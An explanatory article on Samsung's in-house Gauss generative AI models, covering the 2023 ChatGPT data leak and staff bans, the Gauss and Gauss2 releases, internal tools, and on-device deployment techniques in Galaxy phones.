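# Samsung Gauss: Samsung's own generative AI models since 2023

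## What happened in the 2023 ChatGPT leak at Samsung, and did it lead to Gauss?

Samsung Gauss is a family of generative AI models that Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of phones and memory chips, developed in-house and first showed on 8 November 2023. Samsung (2023) described three models that produce new content on request: Gauss Language for text, Gauss Code for computer code and Gauss Image for pictures. The name honours the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. A year later, Samsung (2024) announced a second generation, Gauss2. Eight months before the first unveiling, employees in Samsung's chip business had pasted confidential material into ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, and journalists have often treated Gauss as the result of this leak.

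### Samsung's divisions and some terms

Samsung Electronics' Device eXperience (DX) Division makes phones, televisions and appliances, and its Device Solutions (DS) Division makes semiconductors. Samsung Research, which built Gauss, is what Samsung (2022) called the advanced research hub for the DX Division. The leak happened in the DS Division, but the strictest ban applied to the DX Division, and much of the confusion about the leak comes from overlooking this difference.

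Gauss Language and the model behind ChatGPT are both large language models. *ChatGPT and large language models*, published on 14 March 2023 by David C and Paul J, two technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how such models work. An algorithm analyses how the words in a vast amount of text relate to one another and turns those relationships into a probability model. The user types a prompt, such as a question, and the model produces an answer from the relationships it has stored. The usual rough measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. In late 2022, when Samsung and the Korean internet company Naver announced joint work on memory chips, Samsung said that Naver's HyperCLOVA model had more than 200 billion parameters.

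Who can see a prompt depends on where the model runs. ChatGPT is a cloud service, so the user's text travels over the internet to the provider's computers. With on-device processing, the model runs on the phone or laptop, and the text need not leave it. Samsung Research America's *Research Topics* gives privacy as one reason for this approach, but a phone has room only for a small or heavily compressed model. A company can also run a large model on its own servers. David C and Paul J expected that to be very expensive but thought it might suit an organisation's own data. This is roughly what Samsung sought after March 2023.

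### Three incidents in under three weeks

Samsung initially blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces for fear of leaking secrets, but its leaders were keen on the technology. On 22 February the company held an online seminar for executives on ChatGPT and the future of generative AI, where Vice Chairman Han Jong-hee stressed that staff needed to understand it better. On 11 March the DS Division lifted the block for its employees, with a notice telling them to be careful and not to enter private information. The DX Division kept its block.

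Nearly everything known about the following weeks comes from one article, published in the magazine Economist Korea on 30 March. *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023) described three incidents.

- An employee hit an error while running a program that downloads a database of measurements from chip-making equipment. The employee copied all of the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix.
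- Another employee pasted in code that identifies yield and defective equipment, and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. Yield is the share of chips that come out working, a figure that chipmakers guard closely.
- A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, turned the recording into text with Naver's Clova app and gave the text to ChatGPT to draft the minutes. An outside company's software had thus handled the meeting before ChatGPT did.

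All three employees were using the chatbot for the kind of work it is good at, and none of them was stealing anything. That made the problem hard to fix with a warning.

As an emergency measure, Samsung capped each prompt at 1,024 bytes, about a thousand English letters or 340 Korean characters in the common UTF-8 encoding. The cap would stop someone from pasting in a whole program or long transcript at once, but not from entering a short secret or a long one in pieces. Samsung also investigated the employees, raised the possibility of disciplining them, and warned staff that it might block ChatGPT on the company network if there was another leak. A Samsung official told Jeong that the company could hardly confirm an internal matter. Jeong also reported that the Innovation Center, a unit inside the DS Division, was considering an AI service for the company's exclusive use.

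Two later articles give dates that cannot be right, since Jeong had already published the details on 30 March. Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, places the discovery of the three cases in early April, and Choi and Hwang (2023), in *Samsung unveils generative AI Gauss, to be integrated in Galaxy S24*, put the leak in early May.

### The ban of May 2023, and whom it covered

The wider ban came a month later. Bloomberg's *Samsung Bans Generative AI Use by Staff After ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) was based on an internal memo that it said went to staff of one large division on Monday 1 May. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023), in the Korea Economic Daily, identified the division as DX and dated the memo to Friday 28 April. Samsung then confirmed to the Korea Herald that it had sent DX staff a memo the week before, banning generative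 AI on company PCs from 1 May. So the memo probably went out on the Friday and took effect on the Monday.

Samsung barred employees from using ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot or similar tools on company computers, tablets and phones, or on internal networks. It also told them not to enter company information into such tools on their own devices. Violators faced penalties up to dismissal. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Samsung called the restriction temporary and repeated this in a revised memo it shared with Fortune. In June 2026, the DX Division gave its staff access to ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, according to *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide* (Kim, 2026).

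Samsung had also surveyed employees in April, and 65% of respondents thought that such tools carried a security risk. Jo specifies that the respondents were DX staff, so they did not work in the division where the leak had happened. Neither Jo nor Bloomberg gives the number of respondents. The figure shows little more than some sympathy for the ban among the employees it covered.

In the memo, Samsung said it was building its own AI tools for translation, document summaries and software development, and was working on ways to stop sensitive material from reaching outside services.

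The DS Division's response is less clear. Jo wrote that after the incidents it told its staff not to use generative AI for work, but company officials told the Korea Economic Daily that it was sharply curtailing such tools without banning them outright. In *Samsung Electronics to adopt own AI amid ChatGPT security concerns*, a June report in The Korea Times, Kim (2023) also wrote that DS was limiting the length of prompts, while DX was banning generative AI on internal PCs altogether. The account of restrictions without an outright ban at DS is better supported, and it also fits Jeong's original article, in which Samsung asked chip staff to be careful with ChatGPT and threatened to block it only if there was another incident.

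Jeong reported in March that DX had never lifted its block on ChatGPT, so it is unclear why Samsung needed a new ban in May. The May memo probably widened the restrictions, since it also named rival chatbots and set rules for employees' private devices. But the Korea Economic Daily reported that Samsung had previously let engineers use ChatGPT on source code, without limiting this to the chip division, so the earlier DX block may have been looser than Jeong's account suggests.

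### What "leak" means here

The employees sent the material to OpenAI themselves. No one broke into a Samsung system, and no copy of the code is known to have surfaced in public. But Samsung lost control of the material because, as it told staff in March, anything typed into ChatGPT goes to an external server and the company cannot get it back.

OpenAI's rules at the time made this worse. By default, it could use ChatGPT conversations to train its models, and users who objected had to submit an opt-out form, according to *OpenAI Eases Procedure to Opt Out of Inputs Being Used for Training*, a note by the law firm Proskauer. On 25 April, several weeks after the Samsung leak, OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced that users could switch off their chat history. OpenAI would not train on conversations held with history off, and would delete them after 30 days. CIO Dive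 explained that OpenAI already did not train on data sent through its API, which lets customers connect their own software to its models, unless they opted in. In Jeong's account, though, the Samsung employees used ChatGPT itself.

In May, Jo still called it unclear whether other ChatGPT users had received Samsung's secrets. Clarke (2023), in *ChatGPT leaking Samsung chip secrets is iceberg's tip*, had written on 4 April that other users could retrieve them and that the chatbot had "started sharing confidential information", including equipment measurements and yield data. Clarke relied on an account in the trade paper DigiTimes, which relied on Korean media. The earliest Korean report contains no such finding. In it, Jeong wrote only that secrets entered into ChatGPT *can* reach an unspecified number of people. Samsung likewise wrote in its memo that it worried data "could end up" with other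 users.

How these models work also counts against Clarke's version. Three days after the DS Division opened ChatGPT to its staff, David C and Paul J explained that a language model did not automatically learn from what people typed into it, so one user's prompt would not turn up in answers to another. But the provider did store the prompts and would almost certainly use them at some point to develop the service, perhaps in a future version of the model. Someone might also hack the stored prompts or expose them by accident. For Clarke to be right, OpenAI would have had to train on prompts from mid-March and release the resulting model by the first days of April, and that model would have had to reproduce a text that appeared perhaps once in its training data. Clarke gives no example of an answer containing Samsung data, and the claim was very probably false when it appeared. Jeong's phrase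 that the code went in as "learning data" is also too strong, because OpenAI's right to train on a conversation does not show that it did so.

### Did the leak cause Gauss?

The Decoder, a German AI news site, wrote in November 2023 that the leak and the ban "likely led to Gauss", without giving evidence. Samsung's plans that year make the claim plausible. In May Samsung promised in-house tools for translation, summaries and software development. In early June the Korean newspaper Chosun reported that Samsung Research had begun work in earnest that month on a language model for the same three uses, with a first version due by the end of July. Samsung reportedly barred its other in-house software teams from using GPUs, the processors used to train such models, to reserve them for this project. When Gauss appeared in November, it could translate, summarise and write code, and Samsung's employees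 were its first users.

In the reporting on June, *Samsung starts development of its ChatGPT-like Large Language Model for internal use* (Shaik, 2023) and Beebom's *Samsung Developing ChatGPT Alternative, Suggests Report* both tie the project to the leak, but their details appear to come from the one Chosun story and its unnamed officials. Days later, The Korea Times reported that the DX Division had not settled on any timetable for its AI tools.

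Samsung Research was interested in very large models before the leak, and even before ChatGPT. On 9 November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released the chatbot, it hosted a day of talks at the company's annual AI forum. The programme in Samsung Research's *Samsung AI Forum 2022* (2022) includes an outside lecture on large language models, a talk by one of its own vice presidents on "large scale AI", and another by its staff on speeding up the training of deep learning systems. That December, it counted AI of this size among its main technologies of the year, according to the fan site Sammy Fans' *Samsung Research 2022 Tech Trends include 7 core technologies* (2022). None of this shows that Samsung was training a large model of its own. The model in its announcement with Naver that winter was Naver's, and Samsung's part was the memory hardware.

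The chip division, DS, where the leak occurred, did get its own AI system, but it was a separate project from Gauss. The division's head, Kyung Kye-hyun, told employees that it was pursuing customised AI through specialised Korean companies. It planned a model better than GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that then ran the free version of ChatGPT, with basic services in December 2023 and a search tool for company knowledge the following February. Choi and Hwang identified the partner as Naver, and reported that Samsung had described the collaboration in May as a way to raise productivity without letting business secrets escape. This project followed most directly from the leak, and it shows that the leak had not put Samsung off outside suppliers altogether. According to Shaik, Samsung had talked to Google, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI before it chose in-house development at a top-level meeting attended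 by Lee Jae-yong, the head of the company. Shaik does not report the reasons given there.

Samsung clearly had other motives too. In June, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Samsung Electronics to introduce customized AI service this year*, Kyung told students that ChatGPT could write and check code in ten minutes that took an engineer with six years' experience an hour. LG, Kakao, Naver and SK Telecom were all building language models, and it would have been strange for Samsung not to do the same. Gauss also went beyond what Samsung had promised its staff in May. It included an image generator, which does nothing to keep source code off OpenAI's servers, and when Samsung presented the models it spoke of putting them into consumer products.

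The leak and the ban probably sped up Gauss's development. They left the DX Division's employees without a chatbot, and they help explain why the first version was an office tool. They are a weak explanation for why Samsung has generative models at all, and an earlier start to the training could make them weaker still. Work began "in earnest" in June, but some of it may have started earlier, because five months is a short time to build three models from nothing.

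## What are the Gauss models, and who at Samsung presented them?

Samsung first showed Gauss in the final session on the second day of its 2023 AI forum. Samsung Research ran that day's programme and devoted it to generative AI. Two OpenAI researchers, Hyung Won Chung and Jason Wei, gave the opening lectures, six months after Samsung barred DX staff from using OpenAI's chatbot. The Korea Times' *Galaxy phones to feature Samsung's own generative AI* reported that more than 150 guests attended the event at the company's R&D centre in Seoul, though Crouse (2023), in *Samsung Gauss*, places it in neighbouring Gyeonggi Province.

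Daehyun Kim, an executive vice president at Samsung Research's Global AI Center, introduced the models. His published remarks contain little detail. He said Samsung would keep supporting generative AI research and work on it with companies and universities, and that it wanted consumers to benefit. Most of the public information about the first models comes from a press release that describes them by their uses (Samsung, 2023).

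- Gauss Language composes emails, summarises documents and translates. Samsung said that it could also allow "smarter device control" once it was part of a product.
- Gauss Code is the model behind code.i, Samsung's in-house coding assistant. Developers can ask it to explain a piece of code or to write test cases, which check whether a program does what it should.
- Gauss Image generates and edits pictures. It can change a picture's style, add things to it, or turn a low-resolution image into a sharper one.

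Samsung did not disclose the models' sizes, test results or technical design, though it mentioned an AI Red Team that looks for security and privacy problems. At the forum it presented an on-device version. According to The Korea Times, this version could summarise sentences and correct grammar without sending personal information anywhere. Since a phone has room only for a small model, the name Gauss Language probably covered more than one model from the start.

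### Gauss2

Samsung announced Gauss2 on 21 November 2024 at an online developer conference. The senior speaker was Paul Kyungwhoon Cheun, then president and chief technology officer (CTO) of the DX Division and head of Samsung Research. A photograph in The Asia Business Daily's *Smarter 'Gaus' Released... Samsung Electronics Unveils 2nd Generation Generative AI Model* (2024) shows Lee Ju-hyung, a vice president at Samsung Research, introducing the model at the event. Cheun probably announced the model and left the details to Lee.

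Gauss2 is multimodal, so one model handles text, code and images, whereas the first generation had a separate model for each. It is uncertain how much of this worked at launch, because in the same announcement Samsung listed image creation and the understanding of tables and charts among the functions it still planned to add for its employees.

Gauss2 comes in three sizes. Compact is a small model for phones and other devices with little computing power. In a newsroom article of December 2024, Samsung described Balanced as a medium-sized cloud model for tasks such as writing text and code, and Supreme as a large cloud model mainly for workplace use. Samsung also said there that it has its own model to strengthen its position in AI, handle sensitive internal information securely, and adapt the model to particular purposes. The leak fits the concern about internal information, but Samsung did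 not mention it in the article.

Gauss2 supports 9 to 14 human languages, depending on the model's size, and various programming languages. Of the human languages, Samsung named only English and Korean. It also made its own tokenizer, the tool that cuts text into short pieces (tokens) and turns each into a number the model can process. A tokenizer built mostly on English text may cut a Korean word into many small fragments. Since a language model normally runs once for every token it writes, a tokenizer that suits Korean makes Korean answers faster and cheaper.

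Samsung also said that it had developed its own techniques for stabilising training. A large model's error rate should fall steadily during training, but it sometimes shoots up, and engineers may have to go back to an earlier saved copy and repeat the work. Samsung did not explain how its techniques prevent this. A company that adapts someone else's finished model usually keeps that model's tokenizer and has less trouble with instability, so both details suggest, but do not prove, that Samsung trained Gauss2 from scratch.

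### Mixture of Experts, step by step

Samsung used Mixture of Experts for Supreme. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through the whole network. A Mixture of Experts model has several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small network, called the router, that picks a few experts for each token.

The numbers in this example are invented, since Samsung has published none. A model has 4 billion parameters that every token uses, plus eight experts of 5 billion parameters each, for a total of 44 billion. It has to process the token "wafer".

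1. The router calculates a score for each expert. Expert 3 gets 0.6, expert 7 gets 0.2, and the other six share the remaining 0.2.
2. The model keeps the two highest-scoring experts and skips the rest.
3. It rescales the two scores so that they add up to 1. Expert 3 now has a weight of 0.75 and expert 7 a weight of 0.25.
4. Both experts process the token, and the model combines their results by weight. If expert 3 produces the value 8 and expert 7 the value 4, the result is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.

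The token has used 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 billion parameters, about a third of the total. The next token may go to other experts. (A real model repeats the procedure in many layers and with long lists of values, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory use, because any token might need any expert, so all 44 billion parameters have to be kept in memory. This is a reasonable trade-off in a data centre but a poor one on a phone, which may be why Samsung mentions the technique for Supreme and not for Compact.

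Samsung wrote that the model activates the experts "most suitable for specific tasks", which was probably a simplification for a general audience. In most published designs, the router chooses experts separately for each token, and the experts seldom correspond to recognisable tasks such as translation or coding.

Samsung also said that it built Supreme "atop the Balanced model". One common way to build on a finished dense model is to copy its expert-sized block several times, add a router, and train further until the copies differ. If Samsung used this method, the invented model above would have started as a dense model of 4 + 5 = 9 billion parameters. It would now use 14 billion parameters per token, so it would need more computation than the original model but far less than a dense model with all 44 billion. Samsung's claim of "significant reductions in computational costs" is therefore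 best read as a comparison with a dense model as large as Supreme. Supreme may well need more computation than Balanced.

### How good is Gauss2?

Samsung claimed that Balanced and Supreme showed "equal or superior performance" to leading open-source models in coding and in answering in several languages. Open-source here means that anyone can download a model's weights (its trained parameters). Samsung also said the "processing speed per hour" of its two models was 1.5 to 3 times faster. It named no rival models or tests and published no scores.

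Some outlets reported the speed figure as an improvement over the first Gauss. They very probably misread Samsung's sentence about speed, which directly follows the comparison with open-source models and mentions no other baseline. Nam (2024), in *Samsung Electronics unveils generative AI Gauss2 to assist employees*, overstated the quality claim by writing that the two models outperform the open-source ones, since Samsung's wording also allows for equal performance.

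The claims are hard to judge without the names of the rival models. At the time, Meta's open Llama 3.1 models alone ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and a model can easily run faster than one many times its size. "Speed per hour" presumably means how much text a server can process in an hour, which also depends on the chips and on how many requests the server handles at once. If Samsung counted finished answers rather than tokens, its tokenizer could account for part of the lead in Korean. Mixture of Experts might explain why Supreme is fast, but Samsung does not say that Balanced uses it.

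The claims are still plausible, because Samsung had the money and the engineers to match a good open model, especially in Korean. But it published no comparison with ChatGPT, which Nam said was the tool its employees wanted. The open models of November 2024 are also long out of date, so the claims don't show how Gauss compares with its rivals today.

### Gauss 2.3 and later names

Samsung held no comparable launch the following year. The second day of its AI forum in September 2025 had the theme "Generative to Agentic AI", but the published programme (Samsung, 2025) lists no new Gauss model. It does include a talk on knowledge distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and another on fitting language models into phones and televisions.

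Shaik (2025), in *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models*, cites Korean press reports that name the next versions as Gauss 2.3, Gauss 2.3 Think and Gauss O Flash. Samsung Research reportedly used them to make Agent Builder, a tool that lets employees build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) without writing code. Shaik gives no sizes or test scores and does not explain the names. Going by other companies' labels, "Think" probably marks a version that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and "Flash" a faster and cheaper one. The "O" may stand for "omni", as in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but that is a guess. Shaik also dates both Gauss and Gauss2 a year too late, so the details call for some caution.

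The same article describes a new image model. The user supplies reference pictures and describes a change in ordinary language, and the model alters the object while keeping its main characteristics. Samsung reportedly said that employees' use of its image generator had risen 153% since the new version came out, but did not give the starting level.

According to Shaik, Samsung prepared a special dataset so that open-source latent diffusion models could learn more. Models of this type, which include many open-source image generators, work on a compressed version of the picture, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Shaik's remark is unclear. It could mean that Samsung's new image model is an open-source one with extra training, or it could be a garbled comparison between Samsung's model and the open ones.

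Samsung does not appear to have announced a new generation of Gauss in 2026. At the end of April, the newest article tagged Gauss2 in its global newsroom was still from December 2024. Names such as Gauss 3.8 3B and Gauss 4 E2B appeared in test software in November, but Samsung has neither announced nor explained them, according to TecStudio's *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4* (2026).

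### What Samsung has not disclosed

Samsung has published much less about Gauss than developers of open models usually do about theirs.

- It has given no parameter count for any Gauss model. The test software contains the name GaussA 26B-A4B, which by a common convention would mean 26 billion parameters, with 4 billion in use for each request. That would be a Mixture of Experts model, but TecStudio notes that nothing confirms that Samsung follows the convention.
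- It has published no benchmark tables. Its comparison with open-source models gives a range for speed but no scores for quality.
- It has not released the weights. Outside researchers therefore cannot run the models themselves and test the claims.
- It has not said how many experts Supreme has, how many of them each token uses, or which of the three sizes supports 14 languages.
- It has described the training data only in outline. Samsung (2026) speaks of public, licensed and synthetic data for its generative AI in general. Two details are more specific: in December 2024 Samsung said that the model behind its coding assistant had trained on the company's own data, code and processes, and SamMobile (2023) reported a deal to train Gauss on academic papers about telecommunications.

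Samsung has also not said whether the later versions build on other companies' open models. Gauss2's tokenizer and the work on stable training suggest that Samsung developed that model itself. For the versions after it, there is little evidence beyond Shaik's remark about image models and a similarity of names. According to Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026), a hidden menu in the test software lists Gauss 4 E2B next to Gemma and Google's Gemini Nano. Google also uses the label E2B for small models in its open Gemma family, but the shared label is weak evidence, since companies copy each other's naming habits. The separate menu entries do not show that Gauss 4 E2B is independent of Gemma, because a model that Samsung had adapted from Gemma would also need its own entry.

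### Who leads the work now

Daniel Lee, a specialist in AI and robotics, headed the Global AI Center at the start of 2023 and left the post at the end of February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Authority' Daniel Lee Steps Down*. Cheun then took over the center while still running Samsung Research, only days before the chip division opened ChatGPT to its staff. Kim later succeeded Cheun. Samsung's *Speakers*, a list for its developer conference, gives Kim's title as head of the Global AI Center, and Samsung's newsroom still used that title in December 2024.

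Cheun remained head of Samsung Research until the autumn of 2025. On 21 November, Samsung (2025) named Janghyun Yoon, then chief executive of Samsung Venture Investment, to all of Cheun's roles: president, CTO of the DX Division and head of Samsung Research. TrendForce (2025) describes Yoon as an experienced software leader with a strong background in the internet of things (household devices and other objects that connect to a network). Asia News Network's *Samsung taps new AI talent in biggest reshuffle in years* reported that Lee Yoon-soo became head of data intelligence at Samsung Research in the same round of appointments. Lee had led the introduction of Samsung's platform for personalised data on Galaxy products.

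Yoon was still CTO of the DX Division in September 2026, according to *Samsung outlines AI, robotics vision at Silicon Valley forum* (Jo, 2026), and very probably still runs Samsung Research. It is unclear who has headed the Global AI Center since the reshuffle. Kim may still head it, but the public evidence for that is from 2024.

Samsung has hired Juan Carlos Niebles to lead its North American AI centre, Shaik (2026) reported on 21 September in *Samsung hires Stanford AI scholar to lead its AI development*. Niebles had been a research director at the software company Salesforce since 2021. Salesforce's *Juan Carlos Niebles* adds that he is an adjunct professor at Stanford and co-directs the university's Vision and Learning Lab. Shaik reads the appointment as a shift towards physical AI, meaning AI for robots and other machines that act in the world. Yoon's keynote in Silicon Valley three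 days earlier supports this reading, since it was about the products that could come from combining AI with robotics. Niebles's background is better suited to physical AI than to office chatbots, so his appointment may have little to do with Gauss.

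## Where does Samsung use Gauss, in its offices and in Galaxy phones?

Samsung has confirmed that its employees use Gauss and has named most of the tools. It has been much vaguer about the use of Gauss in its phones, where the Galaxy AI brand covers both Samsung's models and Google's.

### Tools for employees

Samsung launched its coding assistant code.i in December 2023, a month after it unveiled Gauss. In November 2024, Samsung reported that about 60% of the DX Division's software developers were using code.i and that monthly use had quadrupled since launch. By then, code.i ran on Gauss2.

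Both figures come from the press release that announced Gauss2, and they measure only uptake. Samsung did not say what it counted as use, or how often a developer had to open code.i to count as a user. Monthly use can easily quadruple when the starting point is the launch month. Samsung also published nothing on how many of code.i's suggestions developers kept, how many bugs the code contained, or whether anyone finished work sooner. Four in ten DX developers did not use code.i, even though they had little choice at the time because the division restricted outside AI tools.

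DX staff have the Gauss Portal, a chat service that summarises documents, translates text and drafts emails. Samsung extended it to overseas subsidiaries in April 2024. That August, the company began using Gauss to sort and summarise calls to its customer call centres. A wrong summary could mislead the next employee who deals with the customer, and Samsung gave no error rate.

The newer tools are known from press reports. In November 2025, Shaik described two of them, relaying a report from the Korean trade publication TheElec. Employees use Agent Builder to build an AI agent by dragging blocks on a screen, such as an input window, a model and an output window. Another block adds DoXA, Samsung Research's document analysis engine, which is supposed to give the agent some understanding of the business context.

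The other tool, Sirius, searches company knowledge in text, tables, images and attachments. It relies on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. The graph might record that a hinge belongs to a phone and that an engineer is responsible for the hinge. A search for the phone can then find the engineer even if no document mentions both. A Samsung Research official told TheElec that Sirius was still a beta service, and that employees mainly used it to look up product development knowledge or find out who was in charge of a technical task. Shaik gives no user numbers for either tool.

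### Outside AI tools after the ban

Samsung called its May 2023 ban temporary, but took three years to give DX staff general access to outside chatbots. In April and May 2026, it had 2,500 employees try Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude and asked which they preferred, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. It opened all three to the division on 12 June.

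Samsung said it wanted employees to choose the tools that best suited their work. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) also quotes a company official as saying that Samsung is keeping Gauss because it is integrated with the company's internal systems. That is a sensible reason, but it is unrelated to the quality of the model's answers.

Reports disagree about when Samsung's chip division, DS, began using outside AI services. On 11 June, The Korea Times wrote that the division had not yet set a schedule for them. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the division was already using Claude and opened ChatGPT to its staff on 12 June, the same day as DX. On 21 June, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced a deployment to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, including chip staff, and to DX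 employees worldwide.

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, so code.i now has a direct competitor inside the company. The 60% figure predates this competition, and a new figure would be a much better measure of how good code.i is.

The chip business also plans to use models from outside Samsung. On 9 September 2026, Samsung (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Samsung will use Mistral's models, including its flagship Mistral Large, to build customised AI for designing and making chips. It plans to use this AI for tasks such as finding defects and optimising equipment. The models will run on computers inside Samsung's own facilities so that sensitive data stays there.

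In two of the three incidents of March 2023, chip employees pasted code into ChatGPT for much the same purposes. The Mistral deal would let chip employees ask for such help without sending the code to another company's servers.

Samsung also led Mistral's latest funding round and took a stake in the company. Han, writing for the Korean news site Edaily, put the whole round, not Samsung's share, at 3 billion euros. Samsung's announcement does not mention Gauss. The chip division had already turned to Naver in 2023, so Mistral is the second outside partner it has chosen for a job that an in-house model might have done. That does not necessarily reflect badly on Gauss, which a different division develops mainly for office work and consumer products.

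### What Gauss does in Galaxy AI

In November 2023, Choi and Hwang reported in a headline that Samsung would put Gauss into the Galaxy S24, and The Korea Times also expected it in Galaxy phones. When the S24 came out two months later, Samsung and its partners talked about Google's models. Google announced that Gemini Pro would write the summaries in Samsung's Notes, Voice Recorder and Keyboard apps, and its image model Imagen 2 would handle generative photo editing. Both ran in Google's cloud.

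This did not rule out a smaller role for Gauss on the phone itself. But in November 2024, ten months after the S24's launch, Cheun still described putting Gauss2 into products as a plan. PhoneArena's *Galaxy S26 series' trump card has finally leaked* says Gauss is "believed to power" some S24 and S25 features, but that Samsung had never explicitly discussed the model in connection with its phones. Samsung presented Galaxy AI as a joint effort with Google.

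In a press release about chip factories, NVIDIA (2025), which makes the processors used to train most large models, wrote that Samsung's "proprietary AI models" power more than 400 million Samsung devices, with functions such as translation and summaries. NVIDIA did not name Gauss. Samsung's target for 2025 was to have Galaxy AI on 400 million devices, so the figure probably counts every device with Galaxy AI, regardless of which company's models provide most of the features.

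According to PhoneArena, a leaker expected Samsung to build Gauss more deeply into the S26, so that features that needed the cloud on older phones could run on the device. This would take up memory, so the phone might close background apps sooner. Shaik reported rumours that the S26 would support Gauss, Gemini and models from the AI search company Perplexity. Neither report includes confirmation from Samsung.

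### How Samsung runs its own model on a phone

The best evidence comes from Samsung engineers in Bangalore and Suwon. *Unlocking the Edge deployment and ondevice acceleration* (Kodavanti, Vajrala et al., April 2026) describes how they ran a 1-billion-parameter model on the Galaxy S24 and a 3-billion-parameter model on the S25. They report that the S25 family uses their approach commercially for eight functions, including correcting, restyling and summarising text and explaining health data.

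Memory is the main obstacle to running a language model on a phone. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for language models, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 48 billion bits, or 6 GB. That is half the memory of a standard S25, which also has to run Android and the user's apps. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model needs 1.5 GB.

This compression, called quantisation, makes the parameters less precise. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the engineers round every parameter to one of them. For the S25 they simulated this rounding during training, which lets the model adjust to it. The measured peak memory use on the S25 Ultra was about 2.5 GB. The extra gigabyte probably holds intermediate results, the text processed so far and parts of the model stored more precisely.

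Eight separate models would still not fit, so all eight functions share one. For each function, the engineers train a small add-on, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x, which stands for a token, by a large table of parameters W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction:

y = xW + s(xAB)

A and B are two narrow tables trained for one function, and s sets the strength of the correction. As an invented example, suppose W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, so 4 million parameters. If A is 2,000 by 16 and B is 16 by 2,000, together they have 64,000 parameters, 1.6% as many as W. To switch from correcting grammar to suggesting replies, the phone replaces A and B and keeps W.

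This is hard on a phone because the chip runs a fixed sequence of calculations, called a graph, that engineers prepare in advance. Kodavanti and colleagues tried three ways of fitting add-ons into the graph and measured them on the S24 with two functions.

| Method | Size | Time to first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without add-ons | 718 MB | 45 ms | 22 ms |
| Separate graphs for each function | 1.1 GB | 45 ms | 22 ms |
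| One graph containing all add-ons, with the unused ones masked | 894 MB | 75 ms | 30 ms |
| One graph that receives the add-on as input | 686 MB | 52 ms | 25 ms |

They chose the last method. It is slightly slower than separate graphs, but the graph does not grow with each new function. Its main restriction is that all add-ons must have the same dimensions.

The engineers also worked on speed. To get more than one token from each pass through the network, they trained extra inputs that make the model predict later tokens as well, and the next pass checks these guesses. In one setting, the model proposes three candidates for the first guessed position and two for the second. Since each of the three can be followed by either of the two, there are 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 guessed tokens to check. The phone checks them all at once, keeps those that match what the model would have generated anyway and discards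 the rest, so wrong guesses should not change the text.

On the S25 Ultra, this raised the speed of text correction from about 20 to 45 tokens per second. AI Brief gained the least, rising from 19 to 26. The average speedup across the eight functions was about 1.9 times. Text correction probably sped up more than average because most of the corrected text is the same as the original, which makes it easy to guess.

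Another technique generates eight suggested replies in parallel. The claimed speedup is up to sixfold, but the published timings for one token per reply, 174 ms in sequence and 63 ms in parallel, amount to a speedup of 2.8 times. The 174 ms figure is also a miscalculation. The formula printed beside it, 23 × 8 + 40, equals 224 ms, which would make the speedup 3.6 times. By the same arithmetic, the speedup would reach sixfold for replies of five tokens or more, provided that a pass for eight replies takes no longer than a pass for one.

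The paper's abstract lists overall improvements of four to six times in memory and speed, while its conclusion lists three times for memory and two times for speed. The measurements are closer to the figures in the conclusion.

Compression usually did little harm to quality. The engineers had ChatGPT 4.5 grade the output of the S25 model and its uncompressed version on four tasks in nine languages. In 34 of the 36 combinations, the compressed model got at least 95% of the uncompressed model's score. The exceptions were suggested replies in Japanese, at 89%, and summaries in Chinese, at 83%. The compressed model sometimes scored higher than the uncompressed one, reaching 109% of its score for correcting Portuguese. Compression is unlikely to improve a model by that much, so differences of a few points mean little. The test compared Samsung's model only with its uncompressed version, so it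 doesn't show whether Gemini Nano, Google's small model for phones, would do better.

Kodavanti and colleagues never mention Gauss. They call their model "proprietary" and "LLaMA-based", after Meta's open Llama models, and decline to describe its training. Samsung probably copied Llama's design and trained the model itself rather than starting from Meta's weights, since the researchers write that the Llama research "inspired" them to build their own. The file size also suggests this, because the smaller model takes up 1,800 MB at 16 bits, or about 900 million parameters, while Meta's smallest Llama has about 1.2 billion.

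The model is probably a version of Gauss described in other terms, though Samsung has not confirmed this. Samsung is unlikely to maintain two separate families of small language models for the same phones, and the model's nine languages match the lower end of the range Samsung gives for Gauss2. If so, the forecasts of 2023 were partly right, because Gauss reached Galaxy phones, but as a small model for short writing tasks, with Google's models doing much of the more demanding work.

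### The model names in One UI 9.5

The name Gauss finally appeared in phone software in November 2026. Sina's *三星自研AI新进展* (2026) reports that the website SammyGuru found it on 19 November in the first test version of One UI 9.5. It was in two apps: Personal Agent Core, which supports AI agents on the phone, and Memory, a new Samsung app.

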